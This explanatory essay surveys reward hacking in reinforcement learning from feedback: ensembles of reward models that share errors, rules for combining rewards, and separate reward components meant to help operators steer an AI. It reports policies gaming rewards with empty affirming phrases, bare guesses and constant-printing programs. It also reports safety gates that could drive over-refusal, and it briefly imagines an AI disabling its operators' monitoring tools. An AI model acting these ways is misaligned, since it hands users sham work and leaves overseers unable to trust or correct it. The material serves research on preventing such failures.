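A policy can exploit a reward model's errors without intending to. Suppose a reward model gives an extra point to any answer that contains a list. Answers with lists then score higher on average, so training makes them more common, even if they are no better. Picking the highest-scoring of 64 answers has a similar effect, even without training the policy. If all 64 are equally good, the winner is the one the reward model overrates most.

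Ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal these errors. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained reward models on people's judgments of summaries. The largest models all picked the preferred summary about 71% of the time. But when one of them chose the best of 64 summaries, it gave its choice an average score of 2.88, while models with different pretraining gave the same choice 2.35. Two models with different pretraining picked the same summary as the best of 16 only 40% of the time.

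### Three ways to combine the scores

The standard rules are to take the mean of the scores, to take the minimum, or to subtract a penalty for disagreement from the mean. The penalty is usually a constant λ times the variance of the scores. Here are three reward models' scores for three responses, with λ = 0.5:

| Response | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
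| B | 9, 2, 1 | 4 | 1 | −2.3 |
| C | 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Between A and B, the mean picks B, which exploits an error in the first model. The other two rules pick A, and the penalty does so for any λ above 0.08.

Now suppose C is a long, confident response that never answers the question, and all three models overrate length. C wins under every rule, and its penalty is zero because the models agree. A different formula wouldn't help, because all three models score C above A and any rule that preserves a unanimous ranking must pick C over A.

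The cautious rules can also reject good responses. If a response scores 9, 9 and 1 and the third model is wrong, both the minimum and the penalty still rank it below A. *Judging the Judges* (2026) raises a related concern that a filter discarding the responses on which judges disagree most could remove cases in which only one judge spots a real safety problem.

Taking the minimum or applying the penalty for disagreement works properly only if the models share a zero point. Reward models learn only the differences between scores, so one model might add 10 to every score for a particular prompt. Its scores would then almost never be the minimum, and they would appear to conflict with the other models' scores on every response. The response with the highest mean would stay the same, because every response's mean would rise by the same amount. Eisenstein and colleagues fix this by adding a small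 term to training that pulls the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) treats ensemble rules as ways of being pessimistic when the reward is uncertain. It argues that a reward model should output a distribution over possible scores, with a single principle for deriving the training reward from that distribution. This could remove the need to choose among ensemble rules, but it would not help if the distribution were confidently wrong about C.

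### Early results with artificial and human labels

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of people to label which of two responses was better and later to grade the trained policy. They trained five much smaller reward models on its labels. These started from the same pretrained network, saw the same data, and differed only in their random seeds, which changed the order of the data and the starting values of the scoring layer. In some runs, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels, because human annotators usually agree only 60–75% of the time.

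The researchers first picked the best of up to 12,500 responses to each prompt. With the minimum or the penalty, the gold score never fell as the number of responses grew, but with the mean it eventually fell when the labels were noisy. All three rules still beat a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

The decline in the gold score was harder to prevent with reinforcement learning. The minimum and the penalty reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty for drifting away from the starting model, with a weight of 0.01, eliminated it without making the policy noticeably worse. A single reward model needed a weight 20 times as large, which made the policy noticeably worse.

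Disagreement among the five models may explain why the rules differed. With noisy labels, disagreement grew about 2.5-fold when the policy was trained on the mean, but only about 20% when it was trained with the disagreement penalty. The policy trained on the mean was moving towards responses like B.

The gold model both wrote the labels and graded the results, so any odd preference it had counted as correct. The experiment therefore could not reveal a flaw that all the members had learned from the labels. Eisenstein and colleagues used human judgments instead. They pretrained five networks from scratch, each with a different seed and a different sample of text, and fine-tuned each one five times. This let them compare ensembles whose members had different pretraining with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

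The table shows how often the response chosen by the reward models beat one from the starting model, according to a larger reward model. Each ensemble averages the scores of five reward models.

| | Summaries, best of 64 | Assistant replies, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Ensemble, different fine-tuning | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Ensemble, different pretraining | 90.0% | 81.6% |

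Pretraining each reward model separately helped more than fine-tuning one network several times, but it takes far more compute. The rule for combining the models' scores made little difference, and the mean was usually at or near the top. Taking the minimum would have given 88.3% instead of 90.0% for summaries.

Reinforcement learning with the ensemble still led to reward hacking. With the smallest reward models, loosening the penalty for drift lowered the evaluator's score for summaries even when the ensemble's members had different pretraining. The evaluator had learned from the same judgments as the ensemble, so it may have shared some of its errors. When the researchers used a separate language model as the evaluator, they found more reward hacking.

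Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, tested an alternative that needs less computation. They trained eight variants of some of a network's layers, then merged them into one reward model. In reinforcement learning, the merged model generally led to higher gold scores than four-member ensembles under any of the three rules, although its gold score also fell after peaking. But their reward models were weak. On a test of human judgments about helpfulness, the single unmerged model agreed with people 44.6% of the time, worse than guessing. The ensembles agreed about 55% of the time and the merged model at most 57.6%.

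### Errors that every member makes

Eisenstein and colleagues identified five kinds of reward hacking that persisted in ensembles whose members were pretrained differently. When they trained an assistant to be helpful, about 50% of its answers contained lists, up from about 8% in the human-labelled examples. Models trained to improve summary quality wrote summaries that were twice as long and copied longer passages from the source. Models trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, since summaries with fewer claims contain fewer errors.

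The examples for summary quality show how reward models can share an error. People slightly preferred longer summaries, but even the summaries they preferred were, on average, much shorter than those the policy eventually wrote. Each reward model could learn that longer is better without learning the length at which this stops being true. The models in an ensemble tend to disagree about close comparisons within the range of their training data, but far outside it they can all extend the same trend. Their disagreement then stays low where the policy most needs correction.

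Models from different developers also share errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven developers judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that is 2.18 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 2.6.

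All nine judges on the panel were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, that would have happened on fewer than one. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. On another set of sentences, the best judge was right 84.2% of the time and the panel 77.7%. More elaborate ways of combining votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. Some of these "errors" are defensible minority views, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree.

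Using more accurate models as judges may not make their errors more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same developer, had the same architecture, or were more accurate.

Shared errors can also lower the reward for correct answers. If all the judges doubt such answers to some kind of question, a policy may learn not to answer those questions. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that the judges' shared doubt became refusal in the trained model, and that a jury of judges did not remove it.

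### When four evaluators reward wrong answers

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a small language model on school mathematics problems without giving it the answers. An evaluator read each solution and was asked whether the answer was correct. The reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". At first, the model acted as its own evaluator. Its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as high as when it was trained with the real answers.

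With much longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed. The solutions filled with empty phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", or repeated the final answer over and over. Rentschler and Roberts compare the evaluator's weakness to acquiescence bias, people's tendency to agree with questionnaire statements regardless of what they claim.

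They then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the model itself and fixed models from three other developers. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy eventually collapsed again. The policy had found formulaic solutions that most of the evaluators accepted.

This average was already fairly cautious, because taking logarithms gives a firm rejection a lot of weight. If three evaluators put the probability of "Yes" at 0.9 and the fourth at 0.01, the reward is the same as if all four had put it at 0.29, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.68. The evaluators also differed from each other far more than copies of one network trained with different seeds would. The experiment shows that diverse pretraining and a cautious rule are not always enough, though it used small evaluators and a single type of problem. Stronger evaluators might have taken longer to exploit.

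Giving the evaluator a few correct answers worked better. Accuracy stayed stable when it had the true answer for 10% of the training problems before judging the solutions, and fell slightly when it had the answer for 1%. Rentschler and Roberts describe this test for the model that evaluates itself, not for the group of four.

The reward is the logarithm of the probability of "Yes", which may explain why so few answers were enough. An empty phrase that raises this probability from 0.9 to 0.99 adds about 0.1 to the reward. An evaluator that can see the true answer might give a wrong solution a one-in-a-million chance of being correct, for a reward of −13.8. Even if this happens on only one problem in a hundred, it lowers the average reward by 0.14, more than the phrase adds. The policy can't avoid the loss by giving correct solutions only on the checked problems, because it can't distinguish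 them from the others.

### What the scores cannot reveal

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out mathematically how much protection an ensemble can offer. In a simple version of their model, judge j gives a response the score

quality + c + uⱼ

where c is an error that all the judges share and uⱼ is judge j's own error. If the errors are independent of one another, then for J judges

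variance of the mean's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = (1 − 1/J) × Var(u)

Suppose the reward models share an error with a variance of 1, and each also has its own independent error with a variance of 3. The error in their average then has a variance of 4 with one model, 2 with three and 1.1 with thirty, and it can never fall below 1. The expected disagreement between the models depends only on their independent errors, so it would be the same if the shared error were ten times as large.

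Next, Afrin and Shihab ask how much this matters when a system picks the highest-scoring of K responses. If very large errors are about as rare as in a bell curve, the winner's score exceeds its true quality by at most

√(2v ln K)

on average, where v is the variance of the mean's error. The formula leaves out any constant that the judges add to every response to the same prompt, which doesn't affect the choice. With 64 responses, the limit is 5.8 for one judge, 4.1 for three and 2.9 for an unlimited number. With 4,096 responses, even an unlimited panel has a limit of 4.1, so the extra search cancels the benefit of going from three judges to infinitely many.

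The guarantee is weaker for reinforcement learning. It holds when each new response depends on earlier scores, but only if the judges' errors stay within the same limits throughout the search. A policy in training may move towards responses on which the judges make larger errors, and Afrin and Shihab say their guarantee does not cover this case.

They also prove that no one can detect the shared error from the judges' scores alone. All three models would give Response C an 8 whether its quality was 8 with no shared error or 1 with a shared error of 7. Telling the two cases apart takes information from outside the ensemble, such as a calculation that checks the answer, or further assumptions about the errors.

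Noise in an outside measure can look like error shared by all the judges. If a human rating is too low, for example, all the judges will seem to have overrated the response. To correct for this, Afrin and Shihab use two outside measures whose errors are unrelated. They multiply the panel's gap from one measure by its gap from the other and average the products. The two measures' noise cancels out, leaving the variance of the panel's own error. In a simulation where the true variance was 0.625, this estimate was always within 0.002 of it.

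Finding two such measures is difficult in practice. Afrin and Shihab compared two learned models as outside measures. The models' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where no program can check the answer. On mathematics, the method gave a valid limit on the panel's error, but the limit wasn't useful because the method had 80 pairs of responses and needed about 100,000.

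Afrin and Shihab also compared six ways to use five judges, including the three standard rules and the best single judge. For each mathematics problem, the judges chose among 32 answers from a very small language model. None of the rules was reliably better than the mean, which picked a correct answer for 10% of the test problems. About 37% of the problems had at least one correct answer among the 32, so the mean picked a wrong answer for nearly three quarters of the problems where a correct one was available. Using five judges instead of one raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points on average.

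Human ratings are expensive, so one option is to collect them only where the reward models disagree. Afrin and Shihab report that Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving tried this in 2022 to choose training data for reward models, and that it worked no better than choosing at random. This method would never select response C for rating. Random sampling would select responses like C as often as the policy produces them, so people would see more of them as the policy came to rely on the flaw.

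## Does combining rewards for different goals protect each goal?

The members of an ensemble are all meant to score the same thing. Trainers also combine rewards for different things, such as whether an answer is correct, short or safe. These rewards can conflict without any of them being wrong, since a correct answer may be long. The trainer has to decide how to combine them into one number, and the policy then learns whatever raises that number most easily.

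### Rules for combining different rewards

The most common rule is a weighted sum:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, list DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, among the systems that use one. According to Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from the chip company NVIDIA, trainers with several rewards generally add them up and apply group relative policy optimization (GRPO) to the total. Within each group of answers to the same prompt, GRPO gives every answer an advantage, which sets how strongly training reinforces it:

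advantage = (R − group average) / group standard deviation

This division discards information. Two answers that score 0 and 1 get advantages of −0.71 and 0.71, and so do two answers that score 0 and 2. An answer that meets two goals then gets no more reinforcement than an answer that meets one. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on turning written music into computer programs, notes that a reward whose values vary widely can also dominate the sum, even if the other rewards have substantial weights.

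Liu and colleagues therefore normalize each reward within the group before adding:

advantage = Σ wₖ × (rₖ − group average of rₖ) / group standard deviation of rₖ

They then rescale the result across the whole batch of prompts. An answer that beats another on both rewards now gets 1.41 instead of 0.71. When they trained a small model to use software tools, its average accuracy was 32.8% with this method and 30.2% with ordinary GRPO. It followed the required format 80.7% of the time, compared with 76.3% under GRPO. Other developers have adopted the method, for example in *APE* (2026), which improves prompts for image generators, and *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026), which trains a model to search for information.

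Liu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3.2 uses a different variant, which subtracts the group average but doesn't divide. In their tool test, a model trained this way with two rewards never learned the format.

A trainer can also set a threshold for one reward and adjust its weight ν during training:

R = r₁ + νr₂, with ν ← max(0, ν + α(τ − average r₂))

The weight rises while the average of r₂ is below the threshold τ and falls once it is above, and α sets how fast the weight changes. The risk-limiting agents described earlier adjust their penalty for costs in a similar way. Li and colleagues give Safe RLHF, a 2024 method for language models, as an example of training with constraints.

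Other rules give losses more weight than gains. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, transform each score x before adding:

f(x) = ln(1 + x) if x is positive, and 1 − e⁻ˣ otherwise

Suppose one action scores 4 for usefulness and −2 for safety, and another scores 1 and 0. The first has the higher plain sum, 2 to 1. After the transformation, the second has the higher sum, because it scores 0.7 and the first scores 1.6 − 6.4 = −4.8. Smith and colleagues tried several such functions in small grid worlds where agents had to carry bottles without dropping them or close doors behind them. They report that agents using the function in this example learned faster than agents using an existing method that puts safety first up to a threshold.

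Under that kind of strict priority, usefulness matters only once the safety score reaches the threshold. If the threshold is −1, the action that scores 4 for usefulness and −2 for safety loses to any action that meets the threshold, however useless. Smith and colleagues argue that strict rules become too rigid with dozens of goals, because almost any action makes something slightly worse, so doing nothing would usually win.

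A gate is a milder form of priority, in which one reward counts only if another has reached some level. Liu and colleagues gave their model credit for a short answer only if the answer was correct. Li and colleagues use a general version, which they call Trust-Anchored Gating. They choose one reward as the anchor and multiply it by a bonus for the others. With two rewards, this is

R = r_anchor × (1 + λr_other) / (1 + λ)

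where λ sets the size of the bonus. The table compares four rules when correctness and brevity are each either 0 or 1.

| Rule | Wrong, long | Wrong, short | Correct, long | Correct, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.9 × correctness + 0.1 × brevity | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Lower of the two | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gate on correctness, λ = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Only the gate gives nothing for a short wrong answer and something for a long correct one.

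### How a policy settles on the easiest reward

Liu and colleagues trained models on math problems, giving them a reward of 1 for a correct answer and another 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens (word fragments). A 1.5-billion-parameter model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 training steps, while its correctness fell. This happened with both ordinary GRPO and separate normalization, but correctness recovered better with separate normalization.

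Training lowered a larger model's accuracy on hard questions from the AIME, an American math competition, from 55.4% to 50.2% with GRPO and 53.1% with separate normalization. Meanwhile, the share of answers over the length limit fell from 85.6% to 2.1% with GRPO and 0.2% with separate normalization. Lowering the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often answers were too long, and only a weight of 0.25 made long answers clearly more common.

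The gate worked better. With separate normalization and a gated length reward, AIME accuracy rose to 57.7%, above the model's starting accuracy, and 12.3% of answers were too long. The gate protected correctness partly by letting the model break the length limit more often.

Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, explain how a policy gets stuck when its rewards for accuracy, format and length are added together. A wrong answer with the right format and length scores 2, while a correct answer with the wrong format and length scores 1. Between training steps 35 and 40, accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090, but the average total rose from 1.445 to 1.973 because the format and length rewards gained about 0.70 between them.

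Accuracy is hard to recover after that. GRPO can reinforce a correct answer only if one appears in the group, and Yuan and colleagues used groups of eight. If all the problems were equally difficult, 91% of groups would contain a correct answer at the earlier accuracy but only 53% at the later one. In the remaining groups, every answer gets an accuracy reward of zero, so that reward cannot reinforce one answer over another. This training reduced a model's average accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems from 55.9% to 37.5%.

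Yuan and colleagues address this by changing the weights during training. A reward gets more weight when its average is lower than the others', when it varies a lot, or when it has stopped improving. Suppose the averages are 0.1 for accuracy and 0.95 for format and length. On its own, the part of their formula that compares averages would give accuracy a weight of 2.6 and the others 0.2 each. The wrong but tidy answer would then score 0.4 and the correct but untidy one 2.6.

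With the full method, accuracy rose to 60.7%, though the format and length scores were about 25 points lower than with fixed weights. The method also improved accuracy from 52.5% to 57.2% when combined with separate normalization. When the rewards were for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which tend to rise together, the average score rose only from 78.9 to 79.5.

Adaptive weighting increases the weight on a reward that lags behind, which is a mistake if that reward is flawed. For example, a faulty checker might give credit for any negative number. An untrained model seldom gives negative answers, so the method would start by increasing the weight on the faulty reward. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't check whether the rewards are sound.

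### Why the short guess wins

Li and colleagues prove that this drift does not depend on poorly chosen numbers in the sum. They call a combination rule symmetric if it treats the rewards alike, giving a response that meets only the first goal the same credit as one that meets only the second. Their theorem covers a policy with three possible behaviours: one that achieves nothing useful, one that favours the primary reward, and one that favours the auxiliary reward. In mathematics, the last two could be a full solution and a short guess.

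Two numbers describe the problem:

- η is the compatibility of the rewards, the chance that a response earns both.
- ρ is the chance that a full solution is correct when it doesn't earn both rewards. It is low for hard problems.

The guess always earns the brevity reward, and it is also correct with probability η. The full solution earns both rewards with probability η. Otherwise, it earns correctness alone with probability ρ and nothing with probability 1 − ρ. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, and a reward equal to the plain sum, the outcomes are:

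| | Both | Brevity only | Correctness only | Neither | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short guess | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 1.10 |
| Full solution | 0.10 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 1.01 |

The guess is ahead by 0.09. For any symmetric rule f, the gap is

(1 − η)(1 − ρ)(f(1,0) − f(0,0))

where f(1,0) is the combined reward for meeting only one goal and f(0,0) the reward for meeting neither. Here it is 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.09. The rule gives the same credit for either reward alone, but the guess never fails to get its reward and the full solution sometimes does. If the problem is harder and ρ is 0.3, the gap grows to 0.63. It disappears only if full solutions never fail or every useful response earns both rewards.

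Li and colleagues prove that GRPO then converges to the guess from any starting policy, provided that meeting another goal never lowers f and that f is always higher for one goal than for none. Raising an answer's reward never lowers its advantage, so on average a guess gets at least as much reinforcement as a full solution, and more unless η or ρ is 1. Full solutions can still become more common for a while, because GRPO reinforces what the policy already does often. In one calculation, a policy that began with 45% full solutions and 5% guesses first moved towards full solutions, but reached 99% guesses after about 10,000 updates.

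The theorem uses the average update at each step, whereas real training uses random samples. It also doesn't cover how long the change takes, which can be a million updates when η or ρ is close to 1.

Whether the outcome is bad depends on what the trainer wants. If the trainer values correctness at 0.9 and brevity at 0.1, the guess scores 0.19 on average and the full solution 0.83, so the policy has learned the wrong behaviour. If the trainer values the two equally, the guess is the better choice.

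With a gate on correctness and λ = 1, the guess earns 0.1 on average and the full solution earns 0.1 + 0.81 × 0.5 = 0.505. Li and colleagues prove that with this gate, GRPO converges to the full solution for any positive λ if correctness is the anchor, ρ > 0 and η < 1.

The theorem for symmetric rules doesn't cover separate normalization, because the advantage then depends on more than the combined reward. In Li and colleagues' calculations with ρ = 0.9, separate normalization also led to the guess when η was 0.1. It kept the full solution when η was 0.2 and most of the policy's useful answers were full solutions at the start.

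### Nine-token answers

Li and colleagues then trained language models on mathematics with a reward for correctness and one of two auxiliary rewards. One was for answers shorter than 200 tokens, which a sensible developer might use. The other was for negative final answers, which imitates a faulty checker, since only about 5% of the problems have a negative answer. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. Pass@4 is the chance that at least one of four attempts is correct.

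| Training reward | Brevity: pass@4 | Brevity: average tokens | Negative: pass@4 | Negative: share of negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 0.634 | 3.9% |
| Sum | 0.220 | 9 | 0.041 | 100% |
| 0.9 × correctness + 0.1 × auxiliary | 0.213 | 9 | 0.616 | 4.1% |
| Lower of the two | 0.219 | 9 | 0.051 | 76.1% |
| Threshold on the auxiliary reward | 0.222 | 9 | 0.040 | 91.9% |
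| Separate normalization | 0.217 | 9 | 0.021 | 100% |
| Gate on correctness | 0.581 | 175 | 0.632 | 4.1% |

With brevity as the auxiliary reward, every rule except the gate produced a bare guess of about nine tokens. Compared with training on correctness alone, the gate lowered pass@4 by about 5 points and made answers 44% shorter.

The threshold rule failed even though it stopped rewarding brevity early in training. Li and colleagues required at least half of the answers to be short and started ν, the weight on brevity, at 0.5. Once all the answers were short, ν fell by 0.025 per step and reached zero after about twenty steps. Training continued on correctness alone, but the answers stayed short, probably because the policy no longer wrote full solutions that the correctness reward could reinforce.

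The separate normalization in this test is an older method related to the one Liu and colleagues proposed, but it lacks the final rescaling. Liu and colleagues' models lost some accuracy but didn't collapse, and the length limit may explain much of the difference. Many correct solutions fit within 4,000 tokens and few within 200, so η was probably much higher in their experiments.

The same thing happened when Li and colleagues trained models to write programs. When they added a reward for finishing within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program did, training on the sum of the rewards gave a pass@4 of 0.108, against 0.593 for training on correctness alone. In one example from a smaller model, the program printed a constant without reading its input. With the gate, pass@4 was 0.585. With a more reasonable limit of 60 milliseconds, the gate gave a pass@4 of 0.595, and the programs ran faster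 than those from training on correctness alone.

The gate's advantage in the brevity tests was large on Qwen but smaller on Llama models. With the plain sum, Llama-3.1-8B still answered between 55% and 62% of problems correctly, because it learned to reason within the test's 128-token limit. It reached 62.7% with the gate and 76.6% when trained on correctness alone. The size of the gate's advantage therefore depends partly on how well a model can solve problems briefly.

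### Why a smaller weight only delays the collapse

A weight of 0.1 on the auxiliary reward should give a guess little value compared with a correct solution, and it does when the group contains a correct solution. Suppose that in a group of eight, one answer is correct and scores 0.9, one is a short wrong guess that scores 0.1, and six score 0. The average is 0.125, so the guess has a normalized advantage of −0.08 and the correct answer has 2.63.

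On a hard problem, a group of eight responses may contain no correct answer. Suppose one response is a guess that scores 0.1 and the other seven score 0. GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the guess an advantage of 2.65. The division cancels the reward's weight, so the advantage would also be 2.65 with a weight of 0.5 or 0.001, and GRPO reinforces guessing on hard problems at full strength.

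Li and colleagues tried auxiliary weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, with the reward for negative answers. Lower weights delayed the collapse, but every run ended with nearly 100% negative answers and 2–3% accuracy, compared with 31% accuracy with the gate. A weight of 0.1 worked for Qwen3-4B with the same reward, as the table shows, but failed for that model when the reward was for brevity.

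Trainers could drop the division by the standard deviation, as DeepSeek-V3.2 does. In Li and colleagues' theoretical model, training then favors the full solution if the auxiliary weight divided by the primary weight is less than ρ, the rate at which the AI solves the problem. If the AI solves a problem 5% of the time, the primary weight must be more than 20 times the auxiliary weight. If some problems are nearly impossible, no single ratio protects the full solution on all of them.

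### What a gate leaves unprotected

A gate protects only its anchor, so the trainer has to choose the right anchor. Li and colleagues propose training a copy of the model on each reward alone for 300 steps, then measuring how unlikely the copy's answers would have been for the original model. The reward that moves the model least becomes the anchor. They reason that a reward with an easy loophole will push the model into strange behaviour, such as giving the same answer to everything. On the Qwen models, the auxiliary rewards moved the model between 2.8 and 23 times as far as correctness did, so the test picked correctness every time.

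These conditions were favourable because the correctness reward was an exact check of the answer or a set of program tests. If the anchor were a reward model that overrates long lists, a poor answer full of lists would pass the gate and also receive the bonuses. Li and colleagues warn that a small movement doesn't guarantee that a reward measures what people want. Their method also assumes that at least one reward has no easy loophole.

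The choice of anchor matters a lot when one of the rewards is for safety. Suppose a chatbot's rewards are helpfulness and safety, each 0 or 1, with λ = 1. If helpfulness is the anchor, a helpful but dangerous answer scores 0.5 and a safe refusal scores 0. If safety is the anchor, the dangerous answer scores 0, the refusal scores 0.5, and an answer that is both helpful and safe scores 1. The chatbot might then refuse too often. If each attempt to help is either dangerous or both helpful and safe, refusing scores higher on average when fewer than half of the attempts are helpful and safe. With λ = 4, a refusal scores only 0.2, so trying to help scores higher on average when more than one in five attempts are helpful and safe.

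The movement test might choose the wrong anchor here. A stock refusal easily satisfies the safety reward, so training on safety alone could move the model a long way and lead the test to pick helpfulness. Neither Li and colleagues nor Yuan and colleagues tested a safety reward, and Yuan and colleagues leave it for future work. Both papers are recent preprints. Li and colleagues' proofs cover only two yes-or-no rewards, but they also trained models with three. With three rewards, the gate kept 90% of the accuracy Qwen3-4B reached when trained on correctness alone, while the sum reduced accuracy to under 2%. Li and colleagues have no method yet for several equally important goals, where no single reward should be the anchor.

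## Do separate scores show what a system values and let people change it?

Every rule in the previous section turns several scores into one total, and the total doesn't show which score made an answer attractive. Steven Byrnes's 2021 post *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control* proposed a way to keep that information. An AI would learn a separate value for each component of its reward but still add the values up to make each choice.

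Byrnes wanted to solve two problems with ordinary value functions. The first is that they don't show why an option scores well. Suppose a future AI is considering a change to its own reasoning, and its operators want to know whether the change would help it think better or would disable their monitoring tools. The value function gives a high number in both cases. The second problem is that value functions are slow to change. If the operators remove part of the reward, temporal-difference learning corrects the value just before the reward on the first run, the value one step earlier on the next run, and so on. Byrnes thinks operators need something more like a steering wheel, which takes effect at once.

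### The two ports again

In Byrnes's scheme, the AI receives each part of its reward separately. One part might reward it for following yesterday's command, and another for following last week's. It learns to predict each part by temporal-difference learning and adds up the predictions to compare plans. The policy, which determines what plans get compared, still learns from the total error. With only these changes, the AI makes the same choices as one with a single reward.

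The mouse with two ports shows what the extra numbers add:

| | Water | Food | Threat | Sum | Sum without threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left port | 0.8 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Right port | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Right minus left | −0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 |

The mouse goes right because the food and safety there outweigh the water it gives up, as the bottom row shows. Suppose the experimenters decide that the threat signal was a mistake because the hawk was a harmless model. If they leave out the threat column, the left port scores 0.8 and the right port 0.7, so the mouse goes left on its next visit. As with thirst, a mouse that had stored only the sums would keep going right.

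This is the same operation as reweighting by need, except that an operator, not the body, sets the weights. Readers of the post pointed out that successor features already make it possible in AI. One also objected that an AI that plans with a model of the world would not have the delay. That is true if the AI plans all the way to the reward. If it stops earlier and relies on a stored value from there, it still needs time to update that value.

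### What people learned from the bars

Researchers call the bottom row of the table a reward difference explanation. According to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Erwig, Juozapaitis and their colleagues proposed it along with a more compact version, the minimal sufficient explanation.

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested whether such information helps people who know little about AI. They built a simple strategy game in which an agent had to attack one of four areas each turn. The agent learned six separate values, one each for damaging and for destroying enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities, and chose the attack with the highest sum. The 124 participants watched the agent make 14 decisions. Some saw bars showing the six values for each possible attack, some saw maps of which parts of the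 game affected those values, some saw both and some saw neither.

Afterwards, participants described how the agent made decisions. People who had seen the bars gave better descriptions on average than people who had not. But of the four groups, only the one with both bars and maps did significantly better than the one with neither.

The bars also exposed a flaw. For many attacks on enemies, they showed heavy predicted losses from damage to friendly forts, although the trained agent seemed to attack friends only when it had no other option. Anderson and colleagues traced this to Sarsa, which had also learned from the random moves the agent made to explore during training, some of which hit friendly forts. The random moves stopped after training, but the learned values still reflected them. Only eight participants noticed the problem, all of them among the roughly 60 who saw the bars.

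Participants also had to predict each attack before seeing it, and the bars helped less with this. In one case, everyone who had seen only the bars guessed wrong, apparently because they didn't know how much the agent's own health affected its choice. In three other cases, the group with the most information did worst and the group with the least did best.

The original scoring counted every wrong guess as equally bad, which may have been too crude. Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the predictions with partial credit in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* and still found no significant difference between the groups. In one decision, the agent valued the four attacks at 31, −28, −284 and −313, so guessing the second-best attack counted as wrong by 59 points and guessing the third-best by 315.

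Predicting a move is harder than the task Byrnes has in mind. His operators would see the components of a plan while the AI was considering it, whereas these participants had to guess from the bars for earlier moves. The study is therefore decent evidence that separate values help people describe an agent and sometimes find its flaws. It does not show whether they would help an operator decide which plans to stop. An earlier survey, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022), also concludes that explanations based on reward need further steps before people can act on them.

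### Forecasts that play no part in the choice

OpenAI's developers had a similar problem with OpenAI Five, which played the team video game Dota 2 against the world champions in 2019. They could not always tell whether it was planning to attack a tower or just doing as much damage as it could in the next few seconds. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes how they used the network's memory to predict future features of the game, including whether the team would win.

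The same paper notes that outputs such as the win probability were not necessary for playing or training. The mouse's three values, by contrast, determine its choice because the mouse adds them up. A forecast that the agent will attack a tower can be accurate even if the tower's destruction is a side effect of something else. The forecast helps developers anticipate what is likely to happen, but it doesn't identify which reward is responsible.

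### When people give only an overall preference

Byrnes's scheme needs a separate signal for each component. Language model trainers often have only people's choices between two responses, without the reasons for them. They can still fit a reward model with several components, but it's difficult to say what each component means.

Suppose one model scores a response as 2 × length + 1 × politeness. Another has the components "length plus politeness" and "politeness", with weights of 2 and −1. The two models give every response the same score. For example, a response with 3 units of length and 1 of politeness gets 2 × 3 + 1 = 7 from the first and 2 × 4 − 1 = 7 from the second. Yet politeness has a positive weight in one model and a negative weight in the other, and no number of overall preferences could show which is right.

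Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) faced this ambiguity in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*. They fitted up to 20 components to many users' preferences. Each user's weights combined a part shared by everyone and a part specific to that user. The individual components had no fixed meaning, so the researchers interpreted only the direction that the components and weights produced together.

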